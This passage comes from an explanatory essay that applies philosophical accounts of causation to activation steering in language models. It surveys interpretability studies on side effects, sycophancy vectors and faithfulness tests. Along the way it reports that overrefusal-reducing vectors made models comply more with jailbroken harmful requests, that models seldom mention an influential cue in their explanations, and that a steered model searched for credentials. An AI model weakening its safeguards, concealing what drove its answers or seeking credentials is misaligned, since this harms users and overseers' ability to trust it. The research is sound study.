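Woodward accepted that the 2010 version was inadequate and replaced it. The new version compares claims about the same effect that already pass the minimal test for causation. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that more fully shows how the effect depends on its causes. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward says a claim can fall short through falsity, by stating a dependence that doesn't exist, or through omission, by leaving out one that does.

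The new version deals with both counterexamples. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is true, but it omits what Sophie does with every other colour. Shapiro and Sober's function gives the value of Y for each value of X, so it omits nothing, and the new version no longer requires a one-to-one match.

A drawback of the change is that proportionality no longer requires the coarser description, "red or not red", though it still permits it. A long list of shades that records whether Sophie pecks at each one now does equally well, because it contains the same information about what her pecking depends on.

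Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, welcomes this result. If a hook can hold 20 pounds and a 32-pound picture falls off it, the explanation can have two parts: what happened (the picture weighed 32 pounds) and how falling depends on weight (anything over 20 pounds falls). Hitchcock prefers the ordinary variable, weight in pounds, to a special one for "over 20 pounds", because weight in pounds also helps to explain the cost of posting the picture and whether someone can lift it. Woodward agrees that the two-part explanation captures the dependence, but thinks it leaves open how much detail an explanation needs.

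Woodward answers the lumping objection by distinguishing variables from values. A target cannot be red and blue all over at the same time, so these are two values of one variable. But someone can tickle Sophie whatever colour the target is, so colour and tickling are separate variables. They can also fail separately, since a blindfold would stop red targets from making her peck but would not stop tickling from doing so. A single lumped variable cannot represent these facts, so it omits some of what pecking depends on and does worse by Woodward's standard than three or four separate variables.

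### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward still needs to say when it is safe to leave out the detail. The answer is a relation called conditional irrelevance. Let X be a coarse variable, such as whether the target is red, and Y a finer one, such as its exact shade. Y is irrelevant to an effect E conditional on X if:

1. some interventions on X change E;
2. some interventions on Y change E;
3. once an intervention has fixed X, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

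Changing the target's shade from scarlet to cyan stops Sophie from pecking, so shade matters. But as long as the target stays red, changing its shade makes no difference, so anyone who knows whether the target is red can ignore its exact shade.

The temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, for example, depend on one another in ways that hold for almost every arrangement of its molecules. Exceptions are possible, but their probability is zero. Conditional irrelevance requires every arrangement compatible with the coarse variables to behave alike. Woodward also gives weaker versions, one of which allows rare exceptions, while another requires irrelevance only within a range that includes the values most likely to occur.

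In some systems, lower-level details make no further difference to behaviour once the higher-level variables are fixed. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that without this property we would need to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer, a situation they call "model chaos". Other systems are intermediate cases. Woodward thinks that facts about neurons probably affect behaviour even when all the psychological variables stay fixed. If so, the best explanation of behaviour will mention both neurons and psychological variables.

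### Blanchard's defence

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a different argument for moderately general explanations. Interventionists think the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than not red" identifies every such intervention that "scarlet rather than cyan" identifies, and many more, so it is more informative.

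The lumped explanation doesn't improve on "red" in the same way. It implies that Sophie would not have pecked if all the possible causes had been absent, but not that changing the target's colour would have been enough, because it leaves open the possibility that someone was tickling her. Each explanation therefore contains information that the other lacks. Blanchard concludes that covering more *alternatives* to the actual state, such as other colours, improves an explanation, but covering *separate* factors, such as tickling, does not necessarily improve it.

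So far, neither "red" nor the lumped explanation is better than the other. Blanchard prefers "red" because he thinks the lumped explanation is misleading. It presents food and tickling as possible causes of this peck, which suggests that preventing them might have prevented it. But nobody was feeding or tickling Sophie, so preventing them would have changed nothing. Blanchard calls this principle Specificity, though other philosophers use that name for a different virtue, fine and selective control.

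The argument applies only to explanations of single events. Blanchard thinks a list of all the causes is a good answer to the question of why pigeons peck in general. The same should hold for language models. A list of causes may explain why they tend to write casually, but not why one particular email is casual.

### Which objections survive

The scarlet-or-cyan and one-to-one objections succeed against the 2010 formulation but not against the 2018 one. However, the survey article *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that, to answer them, Woodward gave up the original ambition of showing that high-level explanations can be objectively better than fully detailed ones. He now argues only that high-level explanations can be just as good, and that they are often the only ones available.

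The lumping objection has been only partly answered. According to the survey, Woodward still needs a precise way to tell when two causes work through separate pathways, and Blanchard's principle may classify many ordinary causes as lumps without an addition. Some descriptions also seem too general even though they are not lists. "Socrates died because he drank poison" covers more possibilities than "because he drank hemlock", but few people would call it a better explanation. *Cohesive proportionality* (Rubenstein, 2023) develops an account that balances generality against how similar the cases under a description are.

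Two further problems matter for neural networks. The first, which the survey calls piggybacking, is that a description can include causally irrelevant detail. "The target was red and black holes exist" tracks Sophie's pecking as accurately as "the target was red", because black holes exist in every situation anyone would consider. A test of dependence alone may not expose the extra detail. The second problem is redundancy. Suzy breaks a window with a rock, but Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Her throw caused the break, even though the break didn't depend on it. The backup routes that complicate removal experiments create the same difficulty.

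### Applying proportionality to activation edits

These philosophers were not writing about language models, so applying their arguments to activation edits is a further step. The arguments apply most easily to a test at two doses. Suppose Kialy and colleagues had tried only their two extreme doses, −150 and 100. They would still have found that formality fell from 0.548 to 0.245, but, like "scarlet rather than cyan", the comparison would not have shown what happens in between. If formality falls steadily as the dose rises, it should be about 0.37 at dose 0. If it stays level until the dose turns positive, it should still be about 0.55 at dose 0. The actual experiment used six doses, which is enough to distinguish these possibilities.

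Hitchcock's two-part explanation suggests reporting such results with both the dose and a dose-response curve. "The dose was 60" is then not too specific, just as "the picture weighed 32 pounds" is not too specific if we also know how much weight the hook can hold.

A feature's strength can be a cause even if different strengths produce the same effect, as in Shapiro and Sober's example. When Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with the feature for unsafe code, searches for credentials fell in both directions. The result also shows why researchers have to specify the effect first. Two quite different strengths give the same result if the effect is "searched or did not search", but each of the three strengths gives a different result if the effect is "searched, used ordinary means or refused".

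Vectors can also carry irrelevant detail. Suppose a researcher subtracts the activation for a formal conference invitation from the activation for a casual party invitation. The difference reflects tone, but probably also the type of event. Adding it may well make replies more casual, but saying that the whole vector caused the change is like saying that Sophie pecked because the target was "red and round" when shape makes no difference. Averaging over many pairs reduces details that vary from pair to pair, but it doesn't remove anything that always accompanies informality in the examples, such as a particular range of topics.

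Patching a whole activation replaces far more, perhaps 4,096 numbers. If the patch succeeds, something among them must matter. But "the reply was casual because the activation had exactly these 4,096 values" is even more specific than "scarlet", since many other activations would presumably also have led to a casual reply.

### Why the smallest sufficient edit may not be the proportional one

Making an edit as small as possible limits how much a researcher changes, but it doesn't necessarily remove the irrelevant detail. That requires proportionality, which is about how well a description captures what the effect depends on. For example, a tiny current in Sophie's cerebellum may be the smallest change that makes her peck, but it doesn't explain why she pecks at scarlet targets.

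The smallest sufficient edit can differ from the proportional cause even when it acts on the right variable. Suppose a model writes casually whenever its component along the informal direction is at least 10. The proportional cause is then "a component of at least 10". On a prompt where the component is 9, the smallest sufficient edit adds 1. Adding 1 would not make the reply casual on a prompt where the component is 4, and on a prompt where it is 12, the reply is already casual. The smallest edit helps to locate the threshold, but one edit on one prompt cannot show that the threshold applies to the component rather than to the size of the change.

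With more than one variable, a minimal edit can also leave out part of the cause. Suppose two neurons have values a and b, and the model writes casually when 2a + b is at least 10. On a prompt with a = 2 and b = 1, the total is 5. Changing one neuron is enough, because raising a to 4.5 brings the total to 10. A researcher who looked for the edit that changed the fewest neurons might conclude that replies are casual whenever a is at least 4.5. Other prompts would show that this is wrong:

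| a | b | 2a + b | Prediction from a alone | Actual reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11 | formal | casual |
| 5 | −1 | 9 | casual | formal |

The shortest edit does better here. It adds 2 to a and 1 to b, so its length is 2.2 instead of 2.5, and it points in exactly the direction that determines the tone. This works because the rule is a weighted sum. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the shortest sufficient edit may point in a different direction on each prompt.

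### Activation scaling

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, made minimality an explicit aim of an edit, alongside two others. Their method changes the length of an activation instead of adding a new vector to it:

h′ = (1 + βα)h

The researchers learn a separate α for each place in the model, while β sets the overall strength and sign. If α is −0.5, setting β to 1 halves the activation, and setting it to −1 makes it half as long again. Training maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

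- *Effectiveness* rewards the edit for making the correct answer beat a wrong one when β is 1, and the reverse when β is −1.
- *Faithfulness* penalises changes to the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, to discourage side effects.
- *Minimality* penalises the sum of the absolute values of all the αs, which pushes many of them towards zero.

In one task, the prompt says that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany. The edit should be able to change the answer to "Berlin" or to "Paris". Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling with steering vectors trained for the same three aims of effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality. On a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scaling at one site per layer requires 912 numbers, while steering vectors require 1,459,200. The two methods traded effectiveness against faithfulness about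 equally well, but scaling produced about 85% of the best compromises between effectiveness and minimality.

The steering vectors also seem to have contained much arbitrary detail. When the researchers fitted them five times on the same prompt, the directions differed each time. The vectors' lengths agreed better across runs and highlighted similar parts of the prompt. A claim that one of these exact directions is the cause is therefore probably too specific.

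But none of the three aims requires an edit to capture all the conditions the answer depends on. A test of how well the edits carried over to other prompts comes closer to requiring this. In the GPT-2 Small results below, a score of 0 means that an edit always flips the answer as intended, and more negative scores are worse.

| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
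|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Scaling that depends on the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

Plain scaling, the smallest edit, did worst in every column. All three methods did much worse on the new template, where the relevant words stood in different positions. The first two attach their numbers to fixed positions, so they can learn to change the fifth token when the city name is what matters. The third calculates each α from the activation itself and can follow a word to a new position. This is closer to Hitchcock's two-part explanation because it combines the actual state with a general rule, but it was only slightly better than steering vectors on the new template. The models are small, the tasks are artificial, and the table covers a single choice of training settings, but making an edit smaller clearly did not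 make it more general here.

### A test based on conditional irrelevance

Conditional irrelevance suggests a more direct test of whether a direction v describes the cause at the right level. The fine-grained variable is the whole activation, and the coarse one is its component along v (its projection on v). The test is to hold the projection fixed and check whether changing the rest of the activation still alters the behaviour.

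A researcher can fix the projection at any value c, for a vector v of length one, with the edit

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

If v = (1, 0) and c = 10, the activation (3, 4) becomes (10, 4), and (8, −2) becomes (10, −2). With ordinary steering, the projection would still depend on the prompt. The researcher applies the edit at every token position in the layer, because attention could otherwise bring in information about tone from unedited positions. Across many different prompts, the rest of the activation then varies while the projection stays the same.

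The effect has to be tone, not the exact text. The rest of the activation presumably carries the subject of the email, so the words will certainly change. There are four possible results:

| Changing c on the same prompt | Changing the prompt with c fixed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Tone changes | Tone stays the same | The projection captures what tone depends on at this layer |
| Tone changes | Tone changes | The projection is one cause among several |
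| Tone stays the same | Tone changes | Tone depends on something else |
| Tone stays the same | Tone stays the same | The test reveals no cause of tone |

The first result would let the researcher explain tone with one number instead of thousands. It would hold only for the values of c and the kinds of prompt tested, as in Woodward's weaker versions of irrelevance. Fixing the projection may also produce activations that no ordinary prompt would.

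This test can detect some piggybacking. Suppose tone depends only on a direction u, but the researcher's vector combines u equally with an inert direction w. Fixing the projection on the combined vector fixes only the sum of the two components. One prompt might have 7 along u and 3 along w, and another 2 and 8. Their tones would differ despite equal projections, showing that the vector was not the right variable. But the test cannot separate the two components if they always rise and fall together.

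Experiments that compare v with random directions already include a weak version of this test, because adding a random vector changes the rest of the activation but barely changes its projection on v. When random edits have no effect, as in Raj's experiments, this is some evidence that the rest of the activation is irrelevant. But a random change rarely resembles the differences between real prompts, which are more likely to include other causes of the behaviour. Researchers who study causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler causal model, use more demanding tests.

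Removing a direction is the special case in which c is 0. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, removal made one kind of response rarer but did not eliminate it. If the remaining responses came from particular prompts rather than from random sampling, the rest of the activation also affected the response. The direction would then be a cause of the response but not a complete description of what the response depends on.

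A researcher who gets this result can add more directions and run the test again, much as Woodward recommends adding neural variables to psychological ones. Sometimes a few directions may be enough. In other cases, the researcher may keep finding differences between prompts after adding each direction, until the description is almost as long as the activation itself. This would be the neural network's version of model chaos. The edits might still control the behaviour well, but no short description of what they change would explain it.

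## The view that the cause must give specific control

Some philosophers hold that a cause explains more if its control over the effect is more *specific*. In 2010, Woodward distinguished two senses of the word. In the first, a cause is specific if its many settings give many different outcomes. In the second, it is specific if it affects one thing and leaves everything else alone. The main switch of a house makes the difference between light and darkness, and "on or off" is the right level of detail for describing it, but it does badly on both senses of specificity. Nobody can use it to dim a lamp, and turning it off also stops the fridge.

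### Many settings, many outcomes

The first sense comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who called it influence. *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber 2017) quotes his definition, under which C influences E if a range of fairly small changes to C would have produced a corresponding range of changes to E, with at least some of the changes to E differing from one another. Lewis used influence to explain what causation is, while Woodward uses it to compare causes and doesn't require the changes to be small. In Woodward's version, each state of the cause should lead to a single state of the effect, not too many states of the cause should lead to the same state of the effect, and most states of the effect should be reachable.

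Philosophers of biology use this idea to explain why scientists cite some causes and treat others as background. *Causal selection in context* (2025) credits the proposal to Kenneth Waters. The standard example is DNA. A cell also needs other machinery to make a protein, but interfering with that machinery tends to have wide-ranging effects, whereas changing the DNA sequence has a distinct effect that depends on the exact change.

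Influence comes in degrees. Weber points out that causes can differ in how many states they have and in how close those states come to matching the effect's states one to one. In bacteria, each DNA sequence gives a different RNA copy. The step from RNA to protein is less exact, because several three-letter stretches of RNA stand for the same amino acid, so different RNA sequences can give the same protein. In animals and plants, splicing agents also have some influence, because they cut the RNA copy of a gene in different ways. This can yield several hundred proteins from one gene, but changes to the gene's sequence could yield vastly more.

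A switch can have a complicated effect without giving fine control over it. In some animals, the presence of a single protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein permits the process rather than instructing it. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores whether specificity can clarify this contrast. The same contrast applies to steering. If adding a vector makes a model write a sonnet, the vector may explain why the reply is a sonnet instead of a letter. It doesn't explain why the sonnet has its particular rhymes unless different doses or variants of the vector give different rhymes.

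Average formality can change gradually as the dose of a vector increases, even if the reply to each prompt changes abruptly. Suppose each of 100 prompts flips from a formal to a casual reply at one particular dose, but the dose differs from prompt to prompt. The share of casual replies would then rise smoothly. The steady fall in average formality that Kialy and colleagues measured could therefore reflect either gradual changes on each prompt or abrupt changes at different doses. Telling these apart would require plotting the scores for each prompt separately.

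### One cause, one effect

The second sense concerns how selective a cause is. For example, an antibody may bind to only one type of antigen, and a gene may affect a plant's colour but not its size. The two senses are independent. A doorbell does only one thing, but it is either ringing or silent. A car's accelerator controls speed finely, but it also changes noise and fuel consumption.

A steering vector can change a behaviour by degrees and still affect other behaviours. Even if each increase in steering strength made Gemma's replies a little more casual, the vector would not be selective, because some replies also switched to another language.

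### Measuring specificity in bits

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure specificity with information theory. They draw on Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, and on later work by Bourrat. The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable's value:

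H(Y) = −Σ Pr(y) log₂ Pr(y)

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The mutual causal information between a cause X and an effect Y is

I = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

The hat means that an intervention set the value of X. H(Y | X̂) is the uncertainty that remains about the effect Y once we know that value, so I is how much knowing the value reduces the uncertainty.

Gebharter and Eronen divide I by three different entropies:

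- I / H(Y) is the specificity of the cause, or how fully the cause determines the effect.
- I / H(X̂) is the specificity of the effect, or how fully the effect reveals the setting of the cause.
- I / H(Y, X̂) divides by the joint entropy of cause and effect. It equals 1 only if their values match one to one. Gebharter and Eronen use it to measure proportionality as Woodward defined it in 2010.

Suppose a researcher applies four doses equally often. The two lower doses always give a formal reply and the two higher ones always give a casual reply. The dose has an entropy of 2 bits and the tone has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the dose leaves no uncertainty about the tone, so I = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the joint entropy is 2 bits, the same as the entropy of the dose alone. The first row of the table gives the resulting ratios.

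| Case | H(dose) | H(tone) | I | I / H(tone) | I / H(dose) | I / H(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: four doses, two tones | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same switch, doses merged into "low" and "high" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dial: four doses, four tones | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable control: two doses, each giving one of its own two tones at random | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

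Merging the doses raises two of the ratios from 0.5 to 1, although the researcher has no more control over the tone than before. The merged switch and the dial then have the same ratios and are distinguished only by the value of I, which is 1 bit for the switch and 2 bits for the dial. Telling whether a vector is a switch or a dial therefore requires I as well as the ratios.

None of these numbers measures side effects, because each is calculated for a single effect. A researcher could calculate I again for every outcome that should not change. A perfectly selective edit would give 0 bits for each of them. If the two lower doses always produced replies in Hebrew and the two higher doses always produced replies in English, the result for language would be 1 bit.

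### Specificity and higher-level causes

The first two rows of the table describe the same switch at two levels of detail. Merging the doses made the description more proportional but left the specificity of the cause at 1. Gebharter and Eronen use such comparisons to argue that proportionality matters less than its defenders think.

Gebharter and Eronen show that a cause's specificity can never rise when we replace a detailed variable with a coarser one that depends on it. The coarse variable carries information about the effect only through the detailed one, and some of that information may be lost. In one of their examples, the higher-level cause scores better on proportionality (0.085 against 0.069) but worse on specificity (0.158 against 0.195). They argue that the specificity of the cause measures how well an explanation answers Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions,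 and that proportionality is therefore irrelevant to whether higher-level explanations can compete with lower-level ones.

On this analysis, a higher-level explanation is never better than a lower-level one, but it is equally good when the lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant. This agrees with Woodward's 2018 view. But his revised version of proportionality no longer penalises irrelevant detail, so Gebharter and Eronen conclude that the comparison depends only on specificity.

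For a language model, this means that the component along a steering vector, which is a single number, can never be more specific than the whole activation of thousands of numbers from which it is calculated. That is correct as a claim about information, but it makes specificity a poor guide to which description researchers should prefer. Gebharter and Eronen deliberately leave aside practical advantages, such as being easier to understand and compute with. When a network's full specification is already available, those advantages are most of what an explanation can add.

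### The score depends on the doses

Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. In a steering experiment, the researcher sets that distribution by choosing the doses.

Suppose replies switch from formal to casual at a dose of 50. An experiment with doses of 10, 20, 30 and 40 produces only formal replies, so I is 0. With doses of 20, 40, 60 and 80, I is 1 bit. With three doses below 50 and one above, it is 0.81 bits. I changes with the choice of doses, even though the model and the vector stay the same.

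Weber discusses three distributions of variation in biology: all possible variation, the variation that occurs in a population, and the variation relevant to the question. For a steering vector, these might be every dose a researcher could apply, the values that ordinary prompts produce, and some range chosen for a stated reason. A vector could give fine control over behaviour across the first range and have no effect within the second. A specificity score therefore means little unless the researcher reports which doses went into it and how often each was used.

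### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on selectivity in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They made steering vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, refusal and taking the initiative, in each of three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. For each of these, the researchers found the widest range of doses at which the text did not degenerate, then generated replies to 96 prompts at five doses within that range. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

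Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other in between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical significant side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of doses, whereas random directions moved it by about 0.007. Vectors differed widely in selectivity. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, but steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

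The effects also grew almost in proportion to the dose, so steering looks more like a dial than a switch, at least on average and within the range that Ong and colleagues tested. The typical vector seems to do fairly well on the first sense of specificity and badly on the second.

Many of the side effects lay along a single axis, from terse replies to elaborate ones, which accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table of effects. A vector for initiative, for example, may partly be a vector for writing more. Without steering, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only 9–10% of the variation. Ordinary replies differ for many other reasons, which would weaken any shared pattern, but the gap suggests that steering makes behaviours change together that normally vary more independently.

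The similarity between two vectors' directions explained at most 23% of the coupling in side effects, and it cannot explain pairs whose effects on each other have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs.

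### Three kinds of selectivity

Which side effects a study finds depends on where it looks. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity, all of them versions of the second sense:

- *General specificity*: the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity*: the edit preserves behaviour closely related to the target.
- *Robust specificity*: the edit still preserves that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example under adversarial attack.

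They tested all three on overrefusal, where a model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The target behaviour was answering such requests, and the related behaviour was refusing requests that really are harmful. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods ranged from a simple difference of average activations to vectors trained directly on good answers.

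Steering raised compliance with harmless requests by between 4 and 32 percentage points, depending on the model and method. Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics mostly held up. Safety scores on openly harmful requests changed little in most cases, and the largest drop was 10 points. But the edits were less precise than these results might suggest. Goyal and Daumé put 25 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into dropping its safeguards, in front of 100 harmful requests. The steered model did worse than the unedited one in all 20 combinations of model and method, including those using a method designed to protect genuine refusals by making the steering vector perpendicular to a vector for them.

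Their analysis of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, suggests why. Jailbreak prompts shift the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. A vector that increases compliance along the direction separating the two will therefore also make the model comply more with disguised harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt over their own memory. The edit worked and seemed selective on standard tests, but it made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant information.

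### The trade-off with capability

Raj measured how much of steering's effect on behaviour remains when the damage it can do is limited. The experiment covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, model and direction of steering, Raj chose the most effective dose that seemed to lower scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Raj then tested the chosen doses on new questions.

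| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable dose (of 56) | Cases that passed on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the strictest limit, the behavioural effect persisted in 23 of the 24 cases, so most failures came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may not reflect real damage, because Raj required strong statistical evidence that any loss stayed within the limit, which is hard to obtain when the limit is 1 point.

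Interventions that passed these tests could still weaken other abilities. At the doses chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across many steering methods. Stronger edits generally had larger intended effects and larger side effects. No activation steering method had a larger intended effect than a simple prompt without also having more side effects overall, on either of the two models tested. Someone who only wants a casual reply may therefore do better to prompt for one. This comparison evaluates steering as a tool. A prompt's success reveals little about which internal variable matters, because the prompt acts from outside the model.

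### Is the effect specific to the named concept?

An edit can be selective and still work through something other than the concept its vector is named after. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested this for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The paper compared the vector with random directions, scaling each direction until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated, neutral prompts by about the same amount. Luo, Liang and Xuan argue that matching the directions by length is not enough, because edits of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

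The real sycophancy vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits. Luo and colleagues compared it with 960 other directions of three kinds. For the strictest comparison, they used the same example pairs but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as sycophantic.

| Comparison directions | 95% had an effect below | Number that beat the real vector | Share pointing broadly the same way (cosine of at least 0.5) |
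|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Made from scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The real vector clearly beat the first two groups but narrowly failed the preset test against the third. This failure is weak evidence that much of the effect has nothing to do with sycophancy, because the four scrambled directions that beat the real vector were nearly the same as it, with cosines above 0.8. A quarter of the scrambled directions pointed broadly the same way as the real vector. Scrambling the labels often flips the vector or leaves it largely intact, because the differences within the pairs mostly lie along one line.

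In Raj's results, directions made from scrambled labels had almost no effect on average, but the learned vector beat nearly all of them in only 79 of 109 settings, compared with 105 for random directions. This may be because scrambled directions often point along the real vector or directly against it, which would produce large but opposite effects that cancel in the average.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this kind of comparison into a standard of evidence. Models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue made the three main models choose the wrong answer more often, by 64–68 percentage points, but they rarely mentioned it when they explained their choice. The experiment tested whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the information about the cue.

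To find out, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that tracked which answer the cue had named and edited the activation along that direction only, which makes the edit rank-one. One version removed the component along the direction. The other replaced it with the value it would have had if the cue had named a different wrong answer. The effect is measured on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the cue. To pass the standard, an edit has to meet three conditions:

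1. Its effect is distinguishable from zero.
2. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, or a random one that matches the typical spread of activations, has less than half that effect, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty.
3. The comparison direction's own effect is close to zero, between −0.1 and 0.1.

Eftekharizadeh also reports how much each edit changed the activation. Removing a direction subtracts only the activation's component along that direction, so removing two directions of equal length can change the activation by very different amounts.

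The largest effect occurred in Llama-3.2-3B. The fitted direction tracked the cue closely (R² = 0.95), and removing it had an effect of 0.0028, clearly more than removing the random direction did. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of this effect with edits of similar size, so the result failed. Llama-3.2-1B passed with the replacement edit, but the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which may explain its larger effect.

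Eftekharizadeh treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. A failure means only that the experiment has not established the claim, since the model could use the information by another route. The findings of Luo and colleagues give another reason for caution. It is hard to treat the 61–76% as evidence against the cue without knowing how closely the scrambled directions resembled the fitted one. Even the full effect was less than a third of one percent of the effect of changing the cue.

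### Does a side effect defeat an explanation?

A side effect always makes an edit a worse tool for changing one thing, but not always a worse explanation, because most causes have several effects. Smoking causes heart disease as well as lung cancer, and the heart disease does not cast doubt on smoking as an explanation of the cancer. Whether a side effect weakens an explanation depends on how the side effect arises. If a vector makes replies casual and also shorter, the shortening could arise in at least three ways.

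The first possibility is that casual writing is shorter. In that case, the brevity is a further effect of informality and doesn't count against the explanation. The brevity may even support the explanation if casual replies are also shorter when nobody edits the model.

The second possibility is that the vector has two separate components, one for informality and one for brevity. The edit is then less selective than its name suggests, but informality still explains the casual tone, as long as the brevity component does not affect it. The claim "The vector caused the casual tone" includes irrelevant detail, and a vector for informality alone would describe the cause better.

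The third possibility is that the vector acts only on brevity, and short replies sound casual because they leave out greetings and polite phrases. In that case, the informality explanation is wrong. The edit changed the tone without acting on the informality variable, so it was not a proper intervention on that variable.

All three cases produce the same two changes, so counting side effects cannot distinguish them. It is more informative to hold the side effect fixed by comparing steered and unsteered replies of the same length. If the steered replies are still more casual, brevity cannot be the whole explanation. Ong and colleagues made a related check and found that reply length accounted for at most 19% of the couplings they measured.

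The same reasoning applies to a loss of capability. If steering makes a model more sycophantic and slightly worse at mathematics, the decline in mathematics probably doesn't undermine an explanation of the sycophancy. But if steering makes the model invent more facts, a general loss of knowledge is an obvious alternative explanation. Weaker ethical restraint would be a similar alternative in the honeypot experiment.

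Side effects can also show that researchers have described the cause too narrowly and should revise their explanation rather than give up on explaining the behaviour. Goyal and Daumé's vectors seemed to reduce overrefusal, but the jailbreak results suggest that they increased compliance with any request the model classifies as harmless. This broader description explains both the intended effect and the side effect, and it correctly predicts which harmful requests the model will comply with.

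### Complete control that explains little

Even an intervention with no side effects may not give an explanation. In biology, Weber raises this problem for the view that DNA has a special status. Transfer RNA molecules each carry one type of amino acid to the place where the cell assembles a protein. Changing which amino acid each molecule carries could in principle produce many different proteins from the same gene, so transfer RNA has very fine-grained influence. Yet biologists regard it as part of the machinery that assembles proteins. Weber's solution is to count only biologically normal interventions, meaning those that natural processes such as mutation could also cause and that the organism could survive.

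The edit that raises a word's score by adding its output vector is an even clearer example. Suppose a researcher can use it to make the model write any of the 65,536 words in its vocabulary next. If the researcher chooses each word equally often, the choice and the next word each have an entropy of 16 bits, I is also 16 bits, and all three ratios are 1. The edit gives complete control over the next word and has no other effect at that position, yet it explains no more about how the model picks words without the edit than the boost to "cheers" did.

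Weber's restriction would allow some edits of this kind. When a model is about to write "cheers" without any intervention, its final activation already makes that word likely, so a modest edit in the same direction may stay within the normal range.

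## The view that the edit must act through the model's usual causal route

On a stricter view, an edit explains a behaviour only if it changes a mediator, an internal variable through which the prompt normally influences the output. An edit could let a researcher control a model's tone and nothing else, yet not explain why casual emails get casual replies, because it might act on something that emails never affect. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of an effect passes through a mediator.

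### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the main definitions with a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. For any one patient, the drug has three effects on recovery:

- The *total effect* is the difference between taking the drug and not taking it, with the patient free to use aspirin as usual.
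- The *natural direct effect* is the difference the drug makes if the patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The *natural indirect effect* is the difference it makes if the patient doesn't take the drug, but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

These effects are "natural" because the patient's own habits determine the amount of aspirin. A doctor could instead prescribe everyone the same amount and compare patients with and without the drug. Pearl calls the difference a controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed cannot stop the drug from acting directly.

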